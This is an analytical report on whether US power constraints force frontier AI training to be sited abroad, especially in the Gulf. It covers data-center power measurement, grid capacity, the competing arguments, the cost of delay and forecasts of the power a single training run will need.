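# Whether US power constraints force frontier AI training to be sited abroad

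## How a training data center gets its electricity

Training is the computation that produces an artificial intelligence (AI) model from large amounts of data. Frontier training, which produces the most capable models, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips for weeks or months. Most of these chips are graphics processing units (GPUs), and companies run them in data centers that can draw as much electricity as a city. Some officials, companies and analysts say that the United States cannot connect power to the largest training sites fast enough, and that American developers must therefore build abroad in energy-rich countries, especially in the Gulf. People on all sides quote figures in megawatts and gigawatts, often without saying what the figures cover.

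### Power and energy

Power is the rate at which a site uses electricity, and energy is the amount it uses over a period. Engineers measure a large data center's power in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). One GW is 1,000 MW, roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a data center that draws 100 MW through all 8,760 hours of a year uses 876,000 megawatt-hours, or 876 gigawatt-hours (GWh). A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8,760 GWh. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI data centers, compares a 1 GW site to around a million American homes.

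This conversion holds only for a constant draw, which few data centers have. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centers consumed 192,000 GWh in 2024, an average draw of about 22 GW. Data centers use only about half of the grid connection capacity they request, because their owners want redundancy and room for maintenance, though according to the report this share is not well documented. An annual energy figure therefore cannot show how many gigawatts of power plants or wires a data center needs.

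### Chips, computing equipment and the whole facility

A chip's rated power is its manufacturer's figure for the most it should draw under full load. A data center also needs power for the other processors and fast links in each server, for network switches and management computers, and for cooling. Epoch AI used specifications for Nvidia's GB200 systems to estimate how much each group adds at peak operation. For 100,000 chips rated at 1,200 watts (W) each, its multipliers give the following loads.

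| What the figure covers | Multiplier | Load |
|---|---|---|
| Chips alone | – | 120 MW |
| Servers | × 1.53 | 184 MW |
| All computing (IT) equipment | × 1.14 | 209 MW |
| Whole facility | × 1.4 | 293 MW |

The chips account for only about 40% of the total. The last multiplier is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the ratio of a facility's electricity use to that of its IT equipment. It varies with the site and the measurement period. Smith and colleagues estimate an annual average of 1.145 for American facilities that house AI equipment, much lower than the 1.4 in the table, which describes a facility at maximum load. The peak matters more than the average for siting because the power supply has to run both the computers and their cooling on the hottest day.

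Operators can also run chips below their rated power. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a Meta data center with a 150 MW budget for IT equipment and about 83,000 GB200 chips. Meta planned for 960 W per chip instead of 1,200 W, then raised the limit to 1,020 W after measuring the racks' actual consumption. Meta projected that cutting a chip's power from 1,200 W to 1,000 W, a 16.7% reduction, would lower its performance by only 5%, so a site with a fixed power supply can do more computing by running more chips slightly slower. Meta's budget works out at about 1.8 kilowatts (kW) of IT power per chip, compared with 2.1 kW from the multipliers above.

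A data center's power needs depend on the type of chip as well as the number. *Speed-to-Power Dominates Energy Costs for AI Data Centers* (Newkirk, Gerber and colleagues, 2026) gives a 100,000-chip facility a design load of 131 MW, less than half the total in the table. It assumes Nvidia's older H100, which has a much lower power rating than the GB200.

The Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle shows how much these measures can differ. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranks it first, with about 1,037 MW of IT power in November 2026. The whole facility would need about 1,240 MW at the peak PUE of 1.2 that Epoch AI assumes by default for Amazon. Both numbers are capacities, and Epoch AI puts average consumption at such data centers at 60–80% of capacity, or roughly 750 to 1,000 MW here. Any of these three figures could be reported as the site's size.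 All three are estimates, and Epoch AI expects its IT power figures to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

### Training and serving as loads

No user is waiting on a training run, so training can happen far from any city. Inference, which means running a trained model for users, can usually happen far from them too, because the signal delay is small compared with the time the model takes to answer. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers* compares the about 12.5 milliseconds a signal takes to travel the 2,500 km from Texas to New York with the around 10 seconds a model takes to generate a typical 1,000-word answer. The delay is still trivial for Tokyo, which is four times as far from Texas. Self-driving cars and AI-driven video games may be exceptions.

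Distance from users is therefore no obstacle to training in the Persian Gulf or in west Texas, and a developer that can ignore where its users are has many American sites to choose from. Training does require a very large supply of electricity in one place, because the chips in a single run constantly exchange results and companies normally keep them together.

Training and serving also draw power differently. Large training runs can last for months, with servers averaging 70–80% of their rated power, according to Newkirk and colleagues. Measured hourly, such a run looks like a steady industrial load. Serving load rises and falls with usage, and companies size their equipment for the peaks. Smith and colleagues assume that servers used for serving will average only about 20% of their computing capability in 2030, compared with 80% for training. They base these figures largely on conversations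 with industry experts because measurements of serving are scarce.

Power demand during training fluctuates within a single second. The chips compute almost in sync, pause to exchange results, then compute again. *EasyRider* (2026) shows that an H100's power draw drops by about 80% within milliseconds during each pause. If the 100,000 chips in the table behaved the same way, 96 MW of demand would repeatedly disappear and return. A grid has to balance supply and demand continuously, and *EasyRider* reports that some data center projects have failed to win approval because of these swings. The paper proposes a power supply that smooths them inside each rack.

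To keep power draw from dropping when training pauses, Meta runs meaningless calculations on its chips, which reduces the training job's performance by less than 3%. Moving abroad would not remove the power swings, because the software causes them on any grid. In a simulation of a 1 GW data center in *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026), electrical disturbances died away more slowly on a weak grid than on a strong one, although the site stayed stable.

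### From the power plant to the chip

A power plant generates electricity at a moderate voltage. Transformers raise the voltage for transmission, because high voltage reduces losses over distance, and a substation near the data center lowers it again. The public grid meets the customer's own equipment at the point of interconnection. "Interconnection" also means the study, approval and building work that a large user or a power plant must complete before connecting.

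On site, more equipment lowers the voltage in steps, typically from 34,500 volts for distribution around the campus to 480 volts in the computer halls and less than one volt at the chip. Each stage loses some electricity as heat. Mughees and colleagues put the losses at 2–3% in distribution, 2–4% in the battery-backed supply that keeps the computers running through short interruptions, 4–6% in the rack's power supplies and 8–12% in the regulators beside the chips. Together, these stages deliver between 77% and 85% of the electricity that enters them. PUE already includes the first two losses. The last two occur inside the IT equipment, so adding all four to a facility figure would count some of them twice.

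Physical layout further reduces usable capacity. Meta's site divides its supply among main switchboards rated at about 3 MW each. The racks load them unevenly, so some reach their limit while others have power to spare, which leaves 5–10% of the supply unusable.

Most large sites also keep diesel generators for emergencies. Plans for one data center in Amazon's Project Rainier, built for the AI developer Anthropic, include 238 of them. Backup equipment protects the computers, but it can disrupt the grid when many sites switch to it at once. In July 2026, a fault on a transmission line in Northern Virginia led data centers to drop more than 3 GW of demand, the largest such event so far according to Mughees and colleagues. Voltage rose across the region until operators restored normal conditions.

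### Three ways to supply a site

A data center ordinarily buys its electricity from the grid, a shared system of plants and lines in which the other plants make up the difference when one fails. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates interstate transmission, treats the biggest customers as a separate class. Its *Order Instituting Proceeding Under Section 206 of the Federal Power Act* (2026) proposes to define a "large load" as a new commercial or industrial customer with a peak demand of at least 50 MW at one site and a connection above 69,000 volts. Every frontier training site exceeds the 50 MW threshold many times over. The drawback of relying on the grid is that the grid work takes longer than building the data center. *From Grid to Chip* (Song, Kong and colleagues, 2026) gives 5 to 10 years for the grid work and 18 to 36 months for the data center.

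A developer can instead generate power at the site and keep a link to the grid. The industry calls this on-site supply behind-the-meter power because it reaches the computers without crossing the public network. The grid can supply part of the load or serve as backup when the plant is down. To provide backup, the grid operator must hold capacity ready for a customer that seldom uses it, unless the customer agrees to limit its use when supplies are short. This kind of agreement is called flexible demand. A site's power arrangement can also change as it grows. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, was planned to start on its own gas generators and add a grid connection later.

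An islanded site has no grid connection. It avoids the wait for interconnection but can't draw on the grid's shared reserve, so the owner has to build enough spare capacity to cover every breakdown and spell of bad weather. Newkirk and colleagues model two versions for the United States, one with gas generation and diesel backup, the other with solar panels and batteries. They size the power system for the maximum IT load in nearly the worst cooling conditions of the year, then add 5%. The average draw is lower, so the owner pays for more capacity than the site uses on average.

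### Peak hours, firm power and headroom

Electricity is expensive to store in bulk, so a grid must have enough plants and lines for the hour of highest demand, even though much of this equipment is idle for the rest of the year. According to Song and colleagues, planners usually decide whether a grid can serve a new customer by comparing the available capacity with the customer's maximum draw during the annual peak. A grid can fail this test even if it has plenty of energy to sell over the year.

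Firm power is power that can be counted on at any hour, including the peak. No plant is perfectly firm, so planners credit each type with a percentage of its rated output, known as accredited capacity. PJM Interconnection (PJM) runs the grid in 13 eastern and midwestern states and the District of Columbia. Its *ELCC Class Ratings for the 2029/2030 Base Residual Auction* credits nuclear plants with 96%, combined-cycle gas plants with 75%, four-hour batteries with 57%, onshore wind with 37% and solar panels that follow the sun with 7%. These ratings reflect PJM's weather and demand. Solar would receive a far higher rating on a grid where supply is tightest on sunny afternoons.

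Suppose a region has 2,000 MW of nuclear plants, 8,000 MW of combined-cycle gas, 2,000 MW of onshore wind and 4,000 MW of solar, for a total rated capacity of 16,000 MW. At PJM's percentages, its accredited capacity is 1,920 + 6,000 + 740 + 280 = 8,940 MW. If planners require 8,500 MW of accredited capacity to cover the region's own peak and reserve, the region has 440 MW of headroom. A data center with a facility load of 600 MW would exceed that headroom, although the region could easily power it in most hours. Another 1,000 MW of solar would add 70 MW of headroom, and 1,000 MW of nuclear would add 960 MW.

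PJM calculates its capacity requirement by multiplying the forecast peak by one plus the reserve margin, then by the average accreditation of its plants. For the year from June 2027, *27/28 BRA Results* (Langbein, 2025) gives a forecast peak of 164,579 MW, a reserve margin of 20% and an average accreditation of 77.2%. The combined factor is 1.20 × 0.772, or 0.926, so the requirement is about 152,400 MW. This is less than peak demand because it is measured in accredited capacity. It represents roughly 197,500 MW of installed plants, which is 20% more than the peak. Comparing accredited capacity directly with peak demand would make PJM look shorter of power than it is.

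PJM is short of capacity even on the proper comparison. It secures capacity in advance through auctions, and the one for 2027/28 left it 6,517 MW below the requirement. For 2028/29, PJM (2026) reported 149,182 MW of accredited capacity, which is 6,831 MW too little. These shortfalls are a serious warning, but they do not mean that blackouts are imminent. The target reserve is meant to keep expected shortages to about one in ten years, and PJM calculated that the 2027/28 auction still left a margin of 14.4% above the forecast peak. The forecast also includes data centers that developers have yet to build. According to FERC, PJM attributes 30 GW of the 32 GW of peak growth it expects between 2024 and 2030 to data centers.

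A region with headroom may still be unable to connect a particular site because the line is full, the substation lacks a transformer, or the local network is too weak to ride out a disturbance. Mughees and colleagues point out that an energy-rich region can have little firm headroom where a developer wants to build. This applies to a Gulf state as much as to Texas.

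## The argument that American power limits make Gulf sites necessary

On May 15, 2025, President Donald Trump and the president of the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Sheikh Mohamed bin Zayed Al Nahyan, attended the unveiling of a plan for a 5 GW AI campus in Abu Dhabi. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes it as the largest AI campus outside the United States. G42, a state-backed Emirati AI company, is to build the 10-square-mile campus and operate it with several American companies. Nuclear, solar and gas plants will supply the power, with 1 GW in the first phase. The computing is for American hyperscalers and other approved cloud providers. Hyperscalers are the few companies, such as Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Meta, that run data centers at the largest scale.

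The following week, OpenAI announced a 1 GW data center in Abu Dhabi in *Introducing Stargate UAE* and expected the first 200 MW in 2026. According to *AI Arrives In The Middle East*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Ontiveros and Kourabi, 2025), the agreement also let G42 import 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, keeping 20% and passing the rest to American companies. If these were GB200 chips, which need about 293 MW per 100,000 at peak, each year's imports would use roughly 1.5 GW, and filling the campus would take more than three years.

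Analysts, energy executives and officials made the argument that American power limits make Gulf sites necessary. Neither the Commerce Department nor OpenAI mentioned an American power shortage. The department's stated reason for the UAE campus was that American companies could serve nearly half of the world's population from it, because that many people live within 3,200 km of the UAE. OpenAI gave the same reason and added that the UAE would also invest in its American data centers.

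### Who makes the argument

The argument predates the campus. In late 2024 the news site Transformer reported on a series of Gulf deals, including Microsoft's $1.5 billion investment in G42. Konstantin Pilz, a researcher at the Special Competitive Studies Project, told the site that a "power crunch" in the United States was behind them. Transformer also cited a forecast by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that AI data centers worldwide would need 130 GW more power by 2030, while total American generation would grow by only 30 GW. The first figure is global and the second is American, so the 100 GW difference is not an American shortfall.

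The Institute for Progress made the necessity claim most explicitly in its forecast. It wrote that unless growth in American power generation sped up, "the majority of training may still need to happen outside the U.S.," even if most AI power in the United States went to training. Tim Fist, who co-wrote the forecast, told Transformer that the United States could probably build only a few 5 GW data centers by 2030, even with government help. Each would match the entire Abu Dhabi campus in power capacity.

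In January 2025 the research organization RAND published a similar warning in a report by Pilz, Yusuf Mahmood and Lennart Heim. They extrapolated growth in chip supply and projected that AI would need 68 GW of power worldwide by 2027 and 327 GW by 2030. They also estimated that a single training run could need 1 GW in one place by 2028 and 8 GW by 2030, according to TweakTown's *Future AI data center capacity could require 10 gigawatts by 2025*, which reproduces the report's key findings. RAND's *How Much Power Will AI Systems Need?* (2025) warns that if the United States finds no solution, American companies "may be compelled to relocate AI infrastructure abroad". Other organizations have since drawn on the report, including the ITU, a United Nations agency, in *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*. Pilz and Mahmood were also two of Transformer's sources, so the early statements of the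 argument are not all independent of one another.

RAND treated relocation as a harm because it could weaken the American advantage in AI and make theft of intellectual property more likely. It recommended domestic remedies such as simpler permits, not sites in the Gulf. A later RAND brief, *What Is Blocking U.S. Power Expansion for AI*, concludes that domestic reforms could materially increase the power available to data centers by 2030 if policymakers act quickly and together.

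Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis saw relocation as a benefit. They wrote that Gulf countries were becoming trusted partners just as American data center grids "hit their physical limits". They expected the agreements with the UAE and Saudi Arabia to relieve the power bottleneck and give American companies more computing in total. They also stressed Gulf money, which they thought would lower the cost of financing data centers in both regions.

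Gulf officials and their business partners also make this argument. Sultan Al Jaber is the UAE's industry minister and runs ADNOC, the Abu Dhabi oil company, which has energy to sell. *Gulf states aim to provide the power to win the AI race* (Bakr, 2025) reports his claim, made in Washington in June 2025, that data centers would need another 50 to 150 GW by 2030. He complained of "a 20th-century grid, 19th-century permitting systems, and 18th-century policies", but he was describing the world, not only the United States. *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* (UAE Embassy) quotes Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises Cisco, a partner in Stargate UAE. McGurk could not see how to win the AI race without partners who have "massive capital" and "ready access to energy".

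David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, made a more modest case at Davos in January 2026. Combs reports in *UAE partnership will help US win AI race, says Trump adviser* that Sacks said the Abu Dhabi campus could take some of the energy burden off the United States. In the same remarks, Sacks supported letting American companies build their own power plants at data centers in the United States. He had promised in May 2025 that the UAE would fund American AI infrastructure "at least as large and powerful as that in the UAE", according to IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center*. If the UAE completes 5 GW at home and keeps that promise, the United States will have to find power for another 5 GW, which Sacks presumably thought possible when he made the promise.

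Anthropic, one of the large AI developers, rejects the view that regulation and construction obstacles make it impossible to build enough capacity in the United States, although it expects the American AI sector to need at least 50 GW by 2028.

### Necessity, advantage and hedging

The people quoted above make three different claims, and some make more than one at a time. The necessity claim is that American developers cannot get the capacity they need without Gulf power. The advantage claim is that Gulf power is available sooner or costs less. The hedge claim is that some Gulf capacity is worth having in case American projects run late.

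The claim that Gulf sites are necessary is by far the hardest to establish, because one adequate American option would disprove it. Showing that they have an advantage requires comparing real sites, including their construction times and the full cost of power. They could have one even if the American grid had power to spare, and a company might reasonably choose Abu Dhabi for that advantage alone.

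Even if Gulf sites aren't necessary, a developer might build in both countries as a hedge, provided American delays were likely and expensive enough to justify the cost of a second site. The hedge is only useful if the two projects are unlikely to be late for the same reason, and they share some suppliers. Three manufacturers make about 85% of gas turbines, according to Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America’s AI power problem?* (2025), so a turbine shortage could delay a plant in Abu Dhabi as well as one in Texas.

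Sacks's comments at Davos fit the hedge claim. Patel and colleagues make the necessity claim when they write of physical limits, and the advantage claim when they describe the Middle East as rich in cheap energy and capital. Unlike electricity from an Emirati plant, capital can move, so a Gulf fund can pay for a data center in Texas. If American developers lack money, they therefore have a reason to accept Gulf investment but not to build in the Gulf.

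### The premises

Written out in full, the necessity claim has six premises.

1. Frontier training needs a certain amount of firm power by a certain date, much of it at single sites.
2. The American grid cannot connect that much power by then.
3. Nothing else in the United States can make up the difference in time. The main candidates are gas plants at the data center, solar panels with batteries, flexible demand, nuclear plants and federal land.
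4. Gulf states can supply the missing power by the same date.
5. Power is the binding constraint on American AI capacity.
6. Without the missing capacity, the United States would lose its lead in AI.

Many versions of the argument conclude that Gulf sites are necessary because US grid connections are slow. They omit premise 3, which matters most to a developer, since a company can also avoid the grid by building its own power plant in Texas. The argument also depends on how much power premise 1 assumes is needed. Al Jaber's figures range from 50 to 150 GW, and a country that could supply the lower amount might fall far short of the upper one.

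Premise 4 has to hold for quantity as well as speed. Patel and colleagues forecast more than 6 GW of operating data center capacity in the Middle East by 2030, and thought the figure could be significantly higher. Epoch AI, assuming aggressive growth, puts American AI demand at 100 GW in the same year. If the United States were even 25 GW short, 6 GW would close less than a quarter of the gap. Gulf sites could help more with a narrower problem, a shortage of places where one training run can draw several gigawatts.

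Even if the United States really lacked the power, developers could look to countries outside the Gulf. The Institute for Progress itself mentioned a 5 GW campus that the data center company Scala had proposed in Brazil. *The Compute Coalition*, a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace study by Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), agrees that the United States cannot build all the world's AI infrastructure alone. It recommends spreading that infrastructure among democracies, using Canadian hydropower, northern European wind and Australian sun, and advises against relying too heavily on the Gulf.

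RAND and SemiAnalysis both think the United States is short of power, but they disagree about premise 6. RAND thinks the American lead depends at least partly on having the computers on American soil, so moving them abroad damages the lead. SemiAnalysis counts computers in Abu Dhabi as American capacity if American companies use them, so on its view moving them abroad protects the lead. A supporter of Gulf sites has to take SemiAnalysis's view, because on RAND's view moving the computers abroad causes part of the harm it is meant to prevent. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) lists power among the main challenges to American dominance but still predicts that the United States will lead for at least another six years, in part because it controls the production of AI chips and can deny them to rivals.

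### What "forced" and "binding" mean

A developer is forced abroad when no American option can deliver the required power by the required date at a cost that leaves the project worth building, and a foreign site can. Let H be the present value of the best American option, after subtracting the extra cost of fast power and the losses from any remaining delay, and let F be the present value of the best foreign site. The developer is forced abroad if H is zero or less and F is positive. The advantage claim is that both are positive and F is larger. In that case the developer will earn more abroad and may well go, but it could still build a worthwhile project in America.

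By this definition, a power shortage that money can fix raises costs but does not force projects abroad. An American site where power costs twice the normal price still counts as available if the project can afford it.

An input is the binding constraint when its shortage limits how much gets built, so that more of any other input would add nothing. Suppose American companies have enough power at home for 50 GW of AI data centers and enough chips for 53 GW. Power is the binding constraint, and a 5 GW campus in Abu Dhabi raises their total to 53 GW, at which point they run out of chips. If they have chips for only 48 GW, the campus adds nothing, and any chips they install there would otherwise have gone to American data centers. Patel and colleagues assume that power binds first when they say that the Gulf agreements increase the computing available to American companies.

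Some evidence supports this argument. Phillips-Robins and colleagues report that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has said the company's biggest problem is power, not a glut of computing, though this describes only one company at one time. In *14 Ways of Looking at AI*, the former congressman Brad Carson treats it as unsettled whether hyperscalers face real energy constraints and whether they are short of capital. He considers the second question very important for judging the Gulf agreements. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* calls for a better understanding of domestic capacity limits before the government decides how to treat overseas sites.

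### What a developer would pay to avoid delay

Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of a new 100 MW data center that a hyperscaler pays for with its own cash and fills with GB200 chips. The model covers revenue, construction, equipment, operating costs and taxes over 12 years, then values the site at eight times its average yearly earnings before interest, tax, depreciation and amortization. It discounts future cash flows at 6% a year after inflation. It assumes that each chip initially earns $10 an hour and is in use 70% of the time, that the owner replaces the chips every four years, and that grid electricity costs 7.5 cents per kilowatt-hour. The published results average a case in which the site waits for a grid connection and one in which it runs on its own gas generators until the connection is ready.

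Under these assumptions, an American site is worth about $10 billion, and opening it a year late costs $543 million. Doubling the price of electricity costs $441 million, and losing typical state tax incentives costs $338 million. The added cost of electricity is proportional to the price increase, so an increase of about 123% would cancel out the benefit of avoiding a one-year delay.

| Delay avoided | Value saved | Price increase with the same cost | Resulting price per kWh |
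|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $178 million | 40% | 10.5 cents |
| 6 months | $353 million | 80% | 13.5 cents |
| 1 year | $543 million | 123% | 16.7 cents |
| 18 months | $877 million | 199% | 22.4 cents |

The value saved rises unevenly because the model discounts by whole years, a quirk that Phillips-Robins and colleagues acknowledge. The last two columns assume that the developer pays the higher price for the life of the site.

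Most of the cost of delay appears to come from receiving money later. Postponing $10 billion by a year at a 6% discount rate reduces its present value by 10 × (1 − 1/1.06), or $0.57 billion, very close to the model's result. Delay alone can therefore never make the site worthless. If the same $10 billion arrived ten years late, it would still be worth about $5.6 billion. Delay can force a developer abroad only if there is a deadline, such as a rival's next model, after which the capacity is no longer worth having.

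A simpler calculation gives a check on the cost of electricity. A constant 100 MW load uses 876 GWh a year, which costs about $70 million at 8 cents per kWh, so doubling the price adds another $70 million a year. At a 6% discount rate, a dollar a year for 12 years is worth $8.38 today, which puts the total extra cost at about $588 million before tax. The $543 million cost of a year's delay is an after-tax figure. Electricity is a deductible expense, so at the 21% federal corporate tax rate the extra cost falls to about $464 million, or $371 million at an average draw of 80 MW. The check omits state taxes and the terminal value, so it should not match the model exactly, but it gives the same ranking, with a year's delay costing more than a doubled power price.

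A developer seldom has to pay the higher price for 12 years. If it needs expensive power only for the three years before it gets a grid connection, doubling the price costs about $148 million after tax, even if the site always draws full power. The developer could then pay about 37 cents per kWh, more than four times the starting price, before the added expense exceeded the cost of a year's delay.

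These sums are small beside the revenue. The model's data center earns nearly $200 million a month when it first reaches full capacity, so a year's electricity costs about as much as 11 days of sales. Epoch AI estimates that the chips in the leading data centers cost roughly ten times as much as the power. Counting only those two items, doubling the power price raises the total cost by 9% and tripling it by 18%. New Street Research, an investment firm cited by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, assumes more expensive power and estimates that yearly depreciation of computing equipment is about seven times the electricity bill. At that ratio, doubling the power price would raise the combined cost by 12.5%. Newkirk and colleagues found that speed matters more than energy costs for islanded American sites.

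The result depends heavily on how much revenue the chips earn. In the Carnegie model, 5% more revenue raises the site's value by 8.5%. If the effect is the same in reverse, an 11% fall in revenue would cut the site's value by about 19%, and a year's delay would then cost no more than paying double for electricity. Such a fall is plausible because customers who sign long contracts for large volumes usually pay less than the public price, which was at least $10.50 an hour for a GB200 chip in May 2026. The claim that it is worth paying double for electricity to avoid a one-year delay is therefore a rough guide. Paying 50% more would still be worthwhile after a much larger fall in revenue.

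Other considerations raise the cost of delay. Judging by the calculation above, the model includes little beyond postponed profits, but a company that trains its best AI system a year late may lose customers permanently. Chips also lose value in storage if they arrive before power is available. At the model's starting prices, three idle months would cost nearly $600 million in sales. Phillips-Robins and colleagues think this risk will grow as companies commit to chip deliveries further in advance. They describe their 100 MW site as large but no longer big enough for frontier training, and consider the analysis similar for a 1 GW site because most costs scale with the amount of computing. That would make the figures about ten times as large.

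High costs of delay also favor Gulf sites. A developer who would pay double for an American site that opens a year sooner would pay a similar premium for an Emirati one. Carnegie's ranking, which predates the effects of the 2026 war with Iran, puts the UAE slightly ahead of the United States for this reason. But the estimates undermine the claim that developers have to leave because American power is slow or expensive. Developers can afford almost any American source of power that saves them a year, including many that an ordinary factory would reject as too expensive.

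Developers who can afford higher electricity prices may still be unable to get power if the generating equipment has not been built. Newkirk and colleagues cite waiting lists of four to seven years for new gas turbines. One developer can get around the queue by buying another customer's order, but if every developer tries this, they bid up the price of the same turbines and the country gains no power. Higher prices end a US-wide shortage only if they lead manufacturers to make more equipment, persuade other users to give up power, or pay for sources that would otherwise go unused.

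Epoch AI expects power problems to delay American data centers by months, not years. Companies plan to spend several billion dollars on gas power equipment through 2028, compared with trillions on computing equipment, so they could spend several times as much on gas power without raising the total much. AI developers can also outbid other turbine customers, or use existing plants by agreeing to cut their demand at peak hours. The forecast depends on how quickly suppliers respond and how many gigawatts developers need at once.

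## How much power frontier training will need by 2030, and how much of it in one place

Supporters of the claim that US power constraints force frontier training abroad cite two kinds of figure for the firm power needed. Some figures are for a single training run, and others are for all data centers combined. The difference matters for siting because fifty separate 1 GW sites would meet a national demand of 50 GW, but no single site could host a 5 GW run.

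### Forecasting the power of one run

The most detailed public forecast for a single run is EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), which EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, wrote with Epoch AI. It starts from training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer spends on training a model. More compute requires more power unless the chips do more operations per watt or the run takes longer. In yearly growth factors:

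power growth = compute growth ÷ (efficiency growth × run-length growth)

Since 2018, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fourfold a year. The energy efficiency of leading chips has improved by about 40% a year, and training runs have become about 26% longer each year. Dividing compute growth by the growth in efficiency and run length gives 4 ÷ (1.4 × 1.26), or 2.27-fold annual growth in power, close to the 2.2-fold growth that EPRI measured directly. OpenAI trained GPT-4 on a cluster that drew 22 MW. About two years later, xAI trained Grok 3 in a Memphis data center with a peak capacity of around 150 MW. EPRI's figures are for peak demand and include cooling.

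EPRI assumes that compute will keep growing 4.2-fold a year through 2030, with a 90% confidence interval of 3.6 to 4.9, but adjusts the growth rates for efficiency and run length. It assumes that efficiency improves by 33% a year, or by 52% if developers also switch from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers, which take less energy to process. It expects growth in run length to slow to 10–20% a year, because many runs already last about 100 days and a developer who trains for too long loses to a rival who starts later with better chips. Growth of 15% a year would still bring a 100-day run to 200 days by 2030.

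The power needed grows 2.3-fold a year under the combination that needs the least, 4.2 ÷ (1.52 × 1.20), and 2.9-fold under the one that needs the most, 4.2 ÷ (1.33 × 1.10). EPRI sampled all three terms at random and got a central estimate of 2.6-fold, with a range of 2.2 to 2.9. Starting from about 100 MW in early 2025, that range leads to 4 to 16 GW in a little under five years, which is EPRI's forecast for the largest run in 2030. It expects 1 to 2 GW in 2028.

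RAND's estimate of 8 GW in 2030 falls within the range. So does the 9 GW that *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projected for the largest machine, according to a summary reprinted by Human Progress. Agreement among the three estimates is weak confirmation, because Konstantin Pilz worked on both the 8 GW and 9 GW estimates, and Epoch AI itself published the 9 GW figure.

The terms of the formula also affect one another. If developers cannot make runs longer, they may accept slower growth in compute instead of buying more power, in which case demand would not reach the top of the range. More efficient chips may lead them to train bigger models instead of saving electricity. Better algorithms have had that effect so far. They have cut the compute needed for a given result by about two-thirds each year, while total training compute kept quadrupling, so EPRI does not give them a separate term.

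Cost could also slow the trend. Training costs have risen 2.4-fold a year, and at that pace a single cluster would cost hundreds of billions of dollars by 2030. EPRI did not model whether anyone could supply the power, and it is not sure 10 GW runs will be feasible by then. The upper half of its range describes what developers would want if they had enough money and electricity.

A developer short of power can also train for longer. A 200-day run at about 5 GW would do as much computing as a 100-day run at 10 GW.

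### How fast the largest sites are growing

These forecasts can be checked against what companies have built. In September 2026, Epoch AI published a history of the largest AI data center at each point in time, measured by IT power and based mainly on satellite images, permits and company statements.

| Date | Record-holding site | IT power |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | Google Papillion | 237 MW |
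| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 278 MW |
| June 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 398 MW |
| December 2025 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 626 MW |
| March 2026 | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 910 MW |
| June 2026 | Colossus 2 | 946 MW |
| January 2028 (projected) | Meta Hyperion | 1,676 MW |
| March 2028 (projected) | Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle | 1,925 MW |
| May 2028 (projected) | Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin | 2,263 MW |

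The six records for power at a single site through June 2026 fit growth of 2.3-fold a year (90% confidence interval 1.9 to 2.7), which doubles the record every ten months. New Carlisle regained the lead in the autumn with 1,037 MW, but a later update of Epoch AI's database puts Colossus 2 back in front with 1,246 MW. That is about 10% below the trend line, which gives about 1,380 MW for late November.

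Power growth of 2.3-fold a year is near the bottom of EPRI's range for single runs. Epoch AI separately tracks the record for computing capacity at one site, which has doubled every seven months, or grown 3.3-fold a year. Dividing that by the growth in power implies that computing per watt at the leading sites has improved by about 43% a year, which is within the 33% to 52% range EPRI's forecast assumed.

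The projects due in 2028 suggest a slowdown. The trend would require about 4.6 GW of IT power at one site by May 2028, but the largest project that Epoch AI expects by then would have half that. When Epoch AI fitted past and projected records together, it found a break after which growth slowed to 1.5-fold a year, a doubling every 20 months. It treats this as weak evidence of a slowdown, because the later points depend on construction schedules and it may have missed a site. The historical trend is also uncertain, since it rests on six records. In simulations of the likely measurement errors, its growth rate varied from 1.5-fold to 2.9-fold a year.

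If the record grew 1.5-fold a year for three more years, it would rise from 1,246 MW to 4.2 GW in late 2029. At 2.3-fold a year, it would reach 15 GW. Cooling and other overhead would add 20–40%. Single American sites would therefore reach the low end of EPRI's forecast even at the slower rate, if developers can sustain that rate beyond the projects now under construction.

Until 2028, those projects look sufficient for the largest run. EPRI's growth rates imply that it would draw roughly 400 to 700 MW in November 2026. Five American sites already exceed that when cooling is included: Colossus 2, New Carlisle, Stargate Abilene, Meta Prometheus and Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta. The three record sites projected for 2028 have 1.7 to 2.3 GW of IT power, while EPRI estimates that the largest run will need 1 to 2 GW for the whole facility. Operators may divide these sites among several users and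 many smaller jobs, so a single run may not get a site's full capacity.

In June 2026 Epoch AI expected Stargate UAE, the leading Gulf project, to have the computing power of 2.0 million H100 chips by January 2028, just over half the 3.7 million it expected for Meta's Hyperion site in Louisiana.

### Total demand from American data centers

Several companies train frontier models at the same time. If five of them each built a 4 GW training cluster, the clusters alone would need 20 GW. The companies also need power for experiments and for serving users, each of which accounts for roughly as much AI power use as training, according to Epoch AI.

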